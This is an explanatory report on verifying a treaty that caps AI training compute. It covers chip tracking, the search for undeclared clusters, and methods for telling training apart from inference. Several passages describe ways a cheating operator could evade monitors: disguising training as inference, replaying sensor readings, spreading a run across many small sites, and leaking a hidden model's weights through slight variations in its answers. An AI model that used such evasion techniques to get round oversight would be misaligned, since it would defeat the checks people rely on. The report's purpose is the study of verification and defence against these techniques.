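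A treaty would require China to declare its data centres, so it could not satisfy a government that wanted their locations kept secret. But it could reduce suspicion about hidden features, either by letting engineers from both countries examine the tracking hardware or by relying on seals and inspectors instead of modifying the chips. Under the MIRI draft, monitoring would begin with inspectors who have continuing physical access, while the coalition develops tamper-resistant features.

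### Chips made in China

The AI chip supply chain is easy to monitor mostly because it is concentrated in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, but China is building its own. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes AI chips for Huawei, and neither company has to sell anything abroad or tell outsiders what it produces.

Huawei's output is small compared with NVIDIA's. McGuire's generous projections from December 2025 put it at about 5 percent of NVIDIA's total computing power in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027. Export controls on equipment have kept SMIC from making chips more advanced than the "7-nanometre" generation, which NVIDIA last used for a chip released in 2020. Huawei also cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory.

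China's output of AI chips is enormous relative to a sixteen-chip threshold. McGuire's middle estimate is that Huawei would make 400,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2025. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that a 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, so those chips would match about 240,000 H100s. The US Commerce Department expected China to make only 200,000 AI chips that year, but people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. A monitoring regime that began with this much uncertainty could lose track of thousands of clusters.

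Selling China better American chips does not seem to change its plans to make its own. The Trump administration decided in December 2025 to allow sales of NVIDIA's H200, partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found no sign that the policy had weakened China's push for its own chips. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026).

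Without China, a monitoring regime would miss the chips made there, however well it tracked chips elsewhere. But China would jointly lead the MIRI draft agreement, so monitors would be stationed in SMIC's factories as well as TSMC's, though Taiwan's legal status would complicate access to factories in Taiwan.

China would also have different incentives as a member. Chinese companies buy smuggled chips because the United States will not sell them the best ones, and Chinese police have no reason to help enforce a foreign policy aimed at their own country. Under the agreement, those companies could buy chips openly for declared data centres. The Chinese government would also want to stop smuggling, since an illegal cluster anywhere would threaten China too, and its inspectors would be checking American facilities in return. The figure of 450,000 smuggled chips therefore probably overstates how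 much ordinary commercial smuggling there would be under a treaty.

A government that decided to cheat would not need smugglers if it controlled a chip factory and could falsify the factory's records or divert part of a production run. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody can currently build a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips, because the plants are too large and complex. But China already has factories that can make chips good enough to matter at a threshold of sixteen, and monitors would have to be confident that they were seeing everything those factories made.

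This part of the regime will probably get harder to establish the longer governments delay, because Scher and colleagues warn that the bottlenecks in the supply chain become more likely to loosen. Export controls may slow China's chipmakers for now, but they also give China a strong reason to build every stage of the supply chain at home, where foreign monitors would need its permission to enter.

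## Could existing and undeclared chips be found?

Even perfect tracking from the factory would miss the chips already sold. About 20.2 million advanced AI chips exist, according to Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Owners would declare most of these, and inspectors' chances of finding the rest would depend mainly on how small a cluster they had to look for.

### Registering the chips that owners declare

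The MIRI draft agreement gives each state 120 days to locate every covered chip cluster (more than sixteen H100s) on its territory and move it into a declared facility. By the same deadline, the state must send the agency a register of these clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where possible, and the connections between them. It must update the register at least every 90 days.

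Most chips would be easy to register because relatively few facilities hold the vast majority. Scher and colleagues expect that data centres with more than 10,000 H100s could usually stay where they are, while owners of fewer than 1,000 would have to move their chips to larger, secured sites. Governments could encourage owners to come forward by buying their chips or subsidising their electricity. They could also buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them for secret use.

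Scher and colleagues propose working down from the largest clusters. On the first day, officials would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. The later deadlines roughly match the time a cluster would need to complete a banned training run:

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
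| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The match fails between the last two rows. A hidden cluster of 90 chips could finish a banned run in a little over four months but might not be monitored until the second year. The timetable also conflicts with the treaty text, which allows 120 days for clusters of every size. Scher and colleagues evidently expect most owners to report on time and the authorities to spend much longer looking for those who don't.

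Even the declared clusters could be numerous by arms control standards. The IAEA monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres that draw more than 100 kilowatts, roughly the power of 100 H100s. Many of those contain no AI chips, but the estimate also leaves out the smaller sites that would house clusters of 17 to 100 chips.

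### Why not monitor only new chips?

A simpler plan would be to track new chips and let the old ones wear out. Chipmakers' output is growing so fast that the existing stock will soon be a small part of the world's computing power, and AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years.

Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. If a hidden data centre has enough chips to train a dangerous model, it makes no difference that monitored data centres have a hundred times more.

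They also reject voluntary registration. Some owners would refuse, and the United States and China would each assume that the other was holding chips back. Software could not replace a search either. Manufacturers could add location tracking to existing chips by updating their firmware (the software built into a device), but owners could decline to install the update. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling the tracking with essential security patches, which might persuade a careless owner but not one deliberately hiding chips.

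Finding old chips matters most in the first few years. After that, hidden chips would start to fail, and their owners could not replace them if tracking at the factory worked. But sixteen H100s need only about two years to reach the banned level of training, so they could reach it before they wear out.

Old chips also matter more under a low threshold. A company that kept 500 undeclared old chips would be of little concern if the limit were 10,000, but under the MIRI draft it would have a cluster thirty times the permitted size.

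### What satellites can see

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a data centre can be before the usual ways of finding it stop working. The answer depends largely on heat. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the building has to remove, so the cooling equipment outside gives a clue to how much computing happens inside.

| Size (H100s) | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Other buildings that look similar |
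|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings have such units |

Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building is suspicious. A thousand H100s need only the kind of chiller found on many hospital roofs. A hundred fit into a shipping container with their cooling, and an analyst could not tell from the outside what it held.

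The best test of this reasoning is a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the four was a small university cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if nobody is trying to hide facilities, analysts can still find most of those with 10,000 H100s, but the chances fall sharply below that size. They think analysts could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s with full confidence, although concealing 100,000 would be difficult.

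They acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 is based on a single piece of open research. Four misses by one program are weak evidence of what a determined search could do, and intelligence agencies may have much better methods. Better cameras would probably help find sites of a thousand chips, where the equipment is visible but commonplace. Cameras would help less with sites of a hundred chips, which have nothing distinctive to photograph.

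Other remote methods also have limits. Aircraft and drones can take more detailed pictures, but a state can refuse to let them fly over. Sensors can detect the vibration of cooling fans and compressors, even underground, but only if someone has already placed them near the right site. That makes them useful for confirming a suspicion but almost useless for searching a country.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI reached similar conclusions about size before Koopmanschap and Barten published theirs. The MIRI team thought that clusters of 10,000 chips would be relatively easy to find, were unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expected the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their own threshold is far below 100 chips.

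### Following the paperwork

Investigators can use sales records to find chips that satellites can't detect. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

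They use that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This is somewhat reassuring if the worry is a single huge secret data centre, but much less so under the MIRI draft, because a million H100s could make up nearly 60,000 illegal clusters of seventeen chips each.

Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house only 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for the largest facilities. Its project, published as *Data Centers*, combines satellite images and building permits with knowledge of how companies build such sites. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the group warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of AI compute. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts, so a data centre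 just under 100 megawatts could hold more than 75,000 of them.

Governments could learn far more than a research group can. They could demand several years of sales records from chip designers and server manufacturers, and interview the technicians who install cooling systems. Scher and Thiergart think human sources such as interviews, informants and spies could contribute within a year.

Scher and colleagues rated how useful eleven search methods would be for finding clusters of different sizes. For a government looking for sixteen-chip clusters within its own borders, they gave their highest rating to compulsory reporting, payments to owners, undercover operations and surveillance of the black market. They did not count on satellites or power monitoring for clusters of 100 chips or fewer, so a search at this scale would resemble a police investigation into illegal firearms.

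Police can do this work only where they have authority. China would not approve undercover operations by American agents on its territory, and Chinese police would be unlikely to expose a secret project run by their own government. To check on another state, Scher and colleagues would rely more on supply records, whistleblowers and monitoring of smugglers. They argue that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through a supplier that kept records.

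### Looking for steady electricity use

Parshall is more optimistic about finding chips through their electricity use, and examines whether an American regulator with access to power grid data could find clusters as small as sixteen H100s.

The chips and their servers draw about 16 kilowatts in practice, and cooling brings the total to about 26. An average American household uses 1.2 kilowatts, so the cluster draws as much as about twenty homes. Anyone running one on a household connection would very likely be noticed, so the search can concentrate on commercial and industrial customers.

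Plenty of businesses use that much power. Parshall estimates from a government survey that about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts. But most of them use much less at night, whereas a training cluster runs around the clock. Engineers measure this difference with the load factor:

load factor = average load ÷ peak load

A cluster in constant use has a load factor close to 1, compared with about 0.5 for a typical business. Parshall looked at meter readings from 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, and only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share applied to all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,000 to visit, which is manageable.

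Koopmanschap and Barten doubted that looking for steady loads would help much, because they expected a cluster of 100 H100s to blend in with millions of American businesses that have refrigeration, telephone equipment or night shifts. Parshall has better evidence, since the survey found fewer than a million commercial buildings averaging even a quarter of that load. But the 796 buildings were mostly universities and public buildings, which may use less power at night than cold stores and factories, so the list of suspects could be much longer than 7,000.

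Electricity companies already search for smaller loads than the sixteen-chip cluster. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what the cluster would use, because they might be growing cannabis. The practice led to a lawsuit. A utility in Washington State had found 28 unauthorised cryptocurrency mines by early 2018.

The largest precedent is in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates from police records that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using roughly 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and compared the power entering each part of its grid with the amount its customers' meters recorded. Investigators then visited the places where the figures did not match. BC Hydro says it cut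 theft by more than 80 percent.

The precedent is weaker than it first appears because smart meters probably caused most of the fall in theft. Theft had been falling since 2012, and BC Hydro began adding the grid-wide comparison only in late 2014. The comparison also finds only electricity that nobody is paying for. If the owner of an AI cluster paid the bill, no power would be missing, and the utility would have to notice the steady load instead. Utilities have had a commercial reason to look for thieves, but they would look for AI clusters among their paying customers only if a regulator asked them to.

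Parshall also tested whether sensors on power lines could recognise the regular pulses in a training cluster's electricity use. They could in tests that added recorded training loads to measurements from two research campuses. But the United States has about 200,000 local power lines. If each produced one false alarm a day, investigators would receive six million a month.

The grid method depends on data that inspectors can trust, so it suits a government looking for private cheats on its own territory. It is much less useful for checking whether another government is cheating, because that government would control the meters. Parshall also leaves out electricity generated off the grid.

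The power draw that could reveal undeclared chips will also shrink. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation chips perform per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued for five years, hardware as fast as sixteen H100s would draw about 2.5 kilowatts, roughly as much as two American homes.

### How many inspections would it take?

Someone who deliberately conceals a cluster may escape these checks. Parshall therefore also estimates how many random visits inspectors would need to make. The share of candidate sites they have to visit is:

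share = 1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)

Here g is the desired chance of finding at least one hidden site, and S is the number of hidden sites in the project. For a 95 percent chance, inspectors must visit 95 percent of the candidate sites if the project has one site, 26 percent if it has ten, and 3 percent if it has a hundred. The share falls because each additional site gives inspectors another chance to find part of the project.

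The next table gives Parshall's estimates for the United States, assuming inspectors have two years and want a 95 percent chance of success. The lower figures apply if inspectors know they are looking for sixteen-chip sites, and the higher figures apply if they must also consider larger sites.

| Size of the illegal run (FLOP) | Visits a year, site size known | Visits a year, site size unknown |
|---|---|---|
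| 10^27 | 270 | 800 |
| 10^26 | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10^25 | 24,000 | 40,000 |

For comparison, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces American workplace safety rules, makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Finding a project on the scale of the largest known training runs would take far fewer visits. But these estimates assume inspectors always recognise a cluster when they visit the right building. If they missed half the clusters, finding a run of 10^25 FLOP spread across sixteen-chip sites would take 48,000 visits a year.

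Parshall's smallest run is also ten times as large as the smallest run the MIRI draft bans. A single sixteen-chip site could complete the smaller run within the two years, so by Parshall's formula inspectors would have to visit 95 percent of some 235,000 candidate sites, or about 112,000 a year. Random inspections could expose a large network, but using them to catch a single small violator would be very expensive.

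Finding the site might not prove a violation either, since a cluster of exactly sixteen H100s can legally go undeclared. Inspectors would have to show that the chips were being used together with chips at other sites or for prohibited training.

How thorough the inspections need to be depends on what a cheat stands to gain. Parshall uses a result from the mathematics of arms control, which says that a rational actor will cheat only if

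chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the chance of being caught is 95 percent, cheating is worthwhile only when the gain is more than 19 times the penalty. That would deter most companies. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance might still think the gamble worth taking, and it would probably be harder to catch.

### When training is spread over many sites

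A treaty that limits the size of clusters assumes that a large training run needs a large cluster. Rahman challenges this assumption in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The paper models training spread over many small sites and finds that it could pass the proposed limits.

Developers have lawful reasons to train across several sites. The largest runs need more electricity than one location can easily supply, and companies have already combined data centres to train models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish this practice, where one organisation is in charge, from projects in which volunteers contribute chips without a central coordinator. They worry about the volunteer projects partly because there might be nobody a government could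 order to stop. As of mid-2025, however, models from these projects scored worse on tests than other models of similar size.

Spreading a training run across several sites might make them harder to detect, but it does not reduce the computation needed, so the developer would have to buy at least as many chips. Kryś and colleagues point out that export controls and other restrictions on chips therefore remain relevant.

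The MIRI draft's memory limit is one countermeasure. A developer who uses a smaller model to stay within the limit needs more computation to reach the same performance, and therefore more sites.

Parshall's figures suggest that the memory limit works much better against large projects. It makes little difference to the number of sites needed for a run of 10^25 FLOP, but more than doubles the number for 10^26 and multiplies it about 26-fold for 10^27. The limit would be a serious obstacle to anyone secretly trying to exceed the largest models of 2025, but not to someone who only wanted to go slightly beyond the treaty's ban.

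A registry of chip sales would catch projects earlier. If one buyer, or several with the same source of money, bought hundreds of chips in small batches, investigators could ask where the chips had gone. Rahman recommends forensic accounting along with chip tracking for this reason. The MIRI draft would require states only to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, not to register every chip. Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to remain once owners have declared their clusters. That seems optimistic when about a million chips may be unaccounted for, and compulsory registration of every sale would be safer.

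People may be the weakest point of a secret project. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues argue that whistleblower programmes and chain-of-custody checks, which follow each chip from one holder to the next, could still work if developers split training among fairly small clusters. Parshall notes that every additional site adds people who might become suspicious, such as electricians, building staff and server technicians.

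If each person who knows about a project independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that someone reports it is about 5 percent with five people and 87 percent with two hundred. Rewards would raise these figures, and the MIRI draft provides for incentives as well as legal protection. Scher and colleagues also suggest that leaders could present reporting as a patriotic or humanitarian duty. But people who join a secret project are likely to be more loyal than average, and a government can choose them for their discretion. A lone cluster in one company's server room might also need only two or three people.

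Whistleblowers, accountants and random inspections all become more effective as a project grows. None of them offers much protection against a single cluster slightly above the threshold, but a cluster that small could do little, at least with the training methods of 2025.

### Less computing power at each site, but more sites

If the threshold were 10,000 H100s, inspectors would have relatively few sites to search. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, and most of them can be identified by satellite. But anyone could lawfully keep an unmonitored cluster just under the threshold, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. With a threshold of 100 H100s, the same computation would take an unmonitored cluster nearly four months, but the number of data centres above the threshold could rise into the tens of thousands.

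With a threshold of sixteen chips, an unmonitored cluster would need two years. Satellites would not help find slightly larger clusters, and more than 900,000 commercial buildings in the United States alone use enough electricity to contain one. Looking for steady power use might narrow these to several thousand, but only if a government has reliable access to the meters.

A low threshold does help investigators. If the limit were 1,000 chips, someone caught with 500 in a warehouse could say the chips were legal, and inspectors would have to prove that they were part of something larger. Under the MIRI draft, the undeclared warehouse would itself be a violation. A low limit also forces anyone planning a large secret run to split it across more sites or risk using an illegal one.

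The same rule would turn up many harmless violations. A university laboratory that forgot to count an old server would be breaking the agreement, as would a secret training project, and inspectors could not tell the two apart from the outside. Every visit to such a laboratory would take time from the search for larger clusters, which are more dangerous and easier to find. Inspectors could reduce this problem by searching for the largest clusters first, as in the MIRI timetable, but this would leave the smallest ones unmonitored for up to two years.

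## How could inspectors tell what monitored chips are doing?

Inspectors can find a cluster and count its chips without knowing what the chips are computing. Under the MIRI draft agreement, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would be allowed to run existing models for its customers but not to train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. On the MIRI team's assumptions about speed, a hundred of those chips could complete a banned run in about four months, so inspectors would have to detect prohibited training on one chip in a thousand.

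The owner would have good reasons to hide most of the evidence. A company's code and model weights are its main trade secrets, its users expect privacy, and some of its customers may be armed forces. Scher and Thiergart warn that if governments start running AI projects, this information could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

The MIRI draft lets the agency choose its methods. The agency could combine inspectors, cameras, sensors, reruns of declared work and features inside the chips, and change the mix as technology improved.

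### Inspectors and cameras

Scher and colleagues would back up on-site inspectors with tamper-proof cameras. The IAEA already does this at nuclear facilities worldwide, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

Cameras and seals can show that nobody has added or removed a chip, rewired the network or interfered with other monitoring equipment. They can't show whether a chip is training a model, because a rack of chips looks the same either way. They mainly protect the other methods, most of which fail if the owner can secretly move a cable or bypass a sensor.

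### Rerunning a sample of the work

Inspectors could also ask the owner to declare everything the chips do, then check some of the declarations by repeating the work:

1. The owner keeps a record of every job, including the model, the code, the inputs and the results.
2. After the work is finished, inspectors choose some of the records at random.
3. The owner sends the data for those jobs to a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides have helped to secure.
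4. The trusted cluster repeats the work and reports only whether the results match.

The number of checks does not depend on how many records there are. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks catch at least one is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an owner who falsifies 0.1 percent of the records. With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The table applies the formula to a data centre with 100,000 H100s whose owner hides a banned run by declaring that the chips were doing something else. It assumes every record covers the same amount of chip time.

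| Share of chips secretly training | H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 12 days | 300 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 4 months | 3,000 |
| 0.016% | 16 | 2 years | 19,000 |

In every row, inspectors would need about 26 checks a day to catch the run before it finished. The number stays the same because a cheat who uses fewer chips falsifies a smaller share of the records but must do so for longer. If each record covered one hour of one chip's work, rerunning the work for those 26 checks would keep a single chip busy. Catching a run of 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft requires approval, would take about 2,600 checks a day.

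Sampling therefore requires few resources, even under a strict training limit. Building the trusted cluster is harder, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order". Inspectors would have to supply and run the computers so that the owner could not rig them, and the owner would have to control everything that left the room. Controlling what leaves might require a metal cage around the cluster to block radio signals. Results can also differ slightly between machines, so inspectors would have to tolerate small mismatches, and a dishonest owner might construct records that pass the test without having done the work.

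Even a perfect match proves only that the chips did the declared work, and they may have done other work as well. An owner could answer customers a little more slowly than necessary and use the spare capacity to train a model. To rule this out, inspectors need an independent estimate of how much computation the chips did in total.

### Measuring power

Training and inference draw power in different patterns. During inference, a chip passes data through the model in one direction. A training step passes data forward, works backward to find how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The update moves a lot of data to and from memory but requires relatively little arithmetic, so power use briefly dips.

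AI chips already report their power use, temperature and other readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, taught a program to recognise training from more than 1,400 labelled records of these readings. The program was about 98 percent accurate overall but caught only 43 percent of cases where training was disguised in the way that was hardest to detect. A worse problem is that the owner's software reads the sensors and could replay old readings while the chip did something else.

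Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an H200. An inspector could own such a probe, and the chip's software could not alter its readings. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

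Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. A program that had learned from three of the disguises caught the fourth at least 99 percent of the time, except when the fourth mixed ordinary inference with LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on to a model instead of changing all its weights. The program caught that disguise 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the dip in power raised detection to at least 98 percent. LoRA matters for a treaty because it can further train an existing model with little compute.

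A program that learns from known disguises may miss a new one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an alternative in which inspectors record the chip doing permitted work and treat anything that looks different as suspicious. Kimpson's program learned only from inference and idle time on one H200, yet it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden between periods of inference. It took a median of three seconds to detect a burst and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

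This method works only if the recordings used to set the alarm threshold contain no training. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the roughly half an hour of recordings, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training. It gave no sign of the fault and still recognised ordinary training when tested. Inspectors would need to see exactly what the chips were running during the recording, which brings back the problem of access to code.

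Putting a probe on every chip would also require millions of devices, so a single meter for the whole building would be cheaper. About once a second, the chips in a large training run pause computing together to exchange results, which makes the building's power use rise and fall. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to follow this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, from only two meter readings a second.

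An operator could hide training by varying the amount of work in each step. The best disguise found went undetected in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of the runs. In small experiments, the disguise increased the computation needed to reach the same training result by 93 to 267 percent.

The building meter is best at detecting a training run that dominates the data centre. In the simulations, the main job used 90 percent of the power for AI work, and four smaller training runs, using 1.25 percent each, were part of the normal background. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, each of those smaller runs would use about 1,250 chips, enough to break the MIRI draft's ban in nine days.

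Measuring total energy does not solve the problem either, because the same amount of energy can pay for very different amounts of computation. The cost of an operation depends on the chip's voltage, the format of the numbers and even the numbers themselves. A cheat can run the declared work as efficiently as possible and spend the energy saved on hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, express the amount that energy readings alone cannot rule out as:

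hidden work ÷ capacity = [h × (r_high − r_low) + s] ÷ r_hidden

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The terms r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation could plausibly use, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The term s covers uncertainty about cooling and other overheads. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

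In an analysis based on measurements from NVIDIA A100 chips, a power meter could, in the worst case, fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work can use faster 8-bit arithmetic. A schedule designed to match the energy use of honest work could still hide at least 41 percent. When inspectors could also rerun the declared work and knew the most about how the chips were operating, the worst-case figure fell to 5.9 percent.

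That result would help stop a company from secretly using half a data centre, but it leaves a large gap under a limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the same share applied to 100,000 H100s, that would be 5,900 chips, enough to complete a banned run in two days.

### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could make training impractical, instead of trying to recognise it, by limiting how fast groups of chips can communicate. In a large training run, each group works on different data, and the groups must constantly exchange updates to the model. Groups running inference, such as answering users' questions, exchange very little. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a study supervised by a member of the MIRI team, estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 requires each group to exchange about 10^11 bytes a second, while inference requires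 about 10^6, a hundred thousand times less.

The owner would divide the chips into pods, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Scher and Thiergart suggest pods of about 128 chips. Inspectors could check the wiring and watch it with cameras, without seeing any code.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on four A100s in two machines. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes. Of the inference they tried, generating images sent the most data, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes, so a limit of one megabyte a second would allow all of it. They also tested DiLoCo, a training method in which each machine trains alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. DiLoCo cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but its occasional bursts were still far above the limit.

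The test monitored traffic with software on the owner's machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin say such software would be trivial to deceive. Around the same time, the engineering company Amodo built a prototype that enforces limits with separate network processors. The method also assumes a particular style of training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, is mostly inference and might need much less communication.

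Limits on links between pods do nothing about training inside a pod, which is a serious weakness under the MIRI draft. A pod of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in three months without sending anything to its neighbours. Pods could have only sixteen chips each if an illegal run were to take two years, as it would on an unmonitored cluster of the permitted size. Sixteen H100s can hold the largest open models, but companies often spread a model over dozens of chips to serve customers efficiently. If the training limit were instead near the 2025 frontier, pods of 128 would work well, because each would need more than a century to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

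### Recording network traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre in a form that inspectors can't read. Their design, which they presented at ICML in 2026, relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of numbers computed from a piece of data, and changing the data even slightly produces a completely different hash. The process would work like this:

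1. A device on every cable to the outside world overwrites the parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, and sends messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals nothing.
2. The device computes hashes of the data and sends them to the inspectors. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the owner a copy of this signal, so the owner can confirm that nothing else is leaking out.
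3. The owner stores the original data.
4. Inspectors later choose hashes at random. The owner must send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the work.

The hashes prevent the owner from falsifying the record afterwards. The two sides also do not need a processor that they both trust, since each can use a splitter to check the other's equipment. Even on pessimistic assumptions, the hard drives needed to store a year of traffic from 100,000 chips would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centre.

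The device would make it harder to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not stop the training itself. An owner could still hide information in the model's answers, because reruns have to tolerate small differences in wording. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 chips answering questions at full speed could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that gives exactly the same answer every time would prevent most of this leakage, and developers have made progress towards it.

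An operator could also keep a hidden model inside the data centre and send out only its short, valuable answers. Inspectors would need taps on the data centre's internal connections to detect this. The companies Amodo and Ulyssean have built prototype network taps, but Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built their complete device.

### Building the checks into the chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into or added to a chip that reports on or limits the chip's use. It could have the chip sign a certificate stating which code and data produced each result, or stop the chip from working unless it regularly receives a new licence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the RAND paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, concludes that these features could eventually give the most precise view of what chips do, because they observe the computation directly.

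Some of the necessary technology exists. NVIDIA's H100 supports "confidential computing", which lets several parties run an agreed program on their data without revealing it to one another. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of technology with Anthropic to test a model confidentially. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, as of April 2026 the technology was better suited to checks on a single GPU than to certifying a full training run.

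Current chips are also not secure enough for treaty verification. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its and AMD's comparable security features in 2024. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official rating. Those attackers had small budgets and no help from the manufacturer. A government trying to break an agreement would have physical possession of the chips and might control the company that designed them. Manufacturers can't fix most hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

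Scher and Thiergart therefore favour adding a separate security processor beside each existing chip, in a sealed enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the owner's declarations or control which other chips the AI chip could exchange data with. It would be simpler than an AI chip, so both sides could examine it more easily.

### How long secure versions would take

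| Method | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Basic software to monitor links | A few weeks of engineers' time | Sarbakysh and Moskvin |
| Demonstration device for recording traffic | A few months for a small team | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre entrances | Less than 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Separate security processor beside each chip | Less than 2 years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
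| Secure features inside chips | 2 to 5 years, then time to make or retrofit chips | Scher and colleagues |

The first two estimates are for demonstrations, which would still have to withstand expert attacks and then be mass-produced. The estimate for secure chips comes from a 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security. Scher and colleagues repeated it in November 2025 without shortening it because they had seen so little progress. They think retrofitting could take another one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips.

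These estimates assume that the research gets done. Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific research problems were receiving little or no attention in early 2025, partly because ordinary computer security doesn't have to deal with a chip's designer, manufacturer and owner conspiring. The 2026 experiments have begun to address these problems, but they used a handful of chips or simulated data. A commercial data centre, with thousands of jobs starting and stopping, would be a much harder test.

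### Why use several methods at once?

Baker and colleagues recommend building six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect a violation on its own:

- security features inside the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure power and other physical signals, combined with reruns
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

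The layers have different weaknesses. A secret flaw in NVIDIA's chips could defeat the features inside them but would not affect a power meter made by someone else. Code that disguises a workload might get past the meter, but the engineer who wrote it could still tell inspectors. If three methods each missed 30 percent of violations for unrelated reasons, together they would miss fewer than 3 percent.

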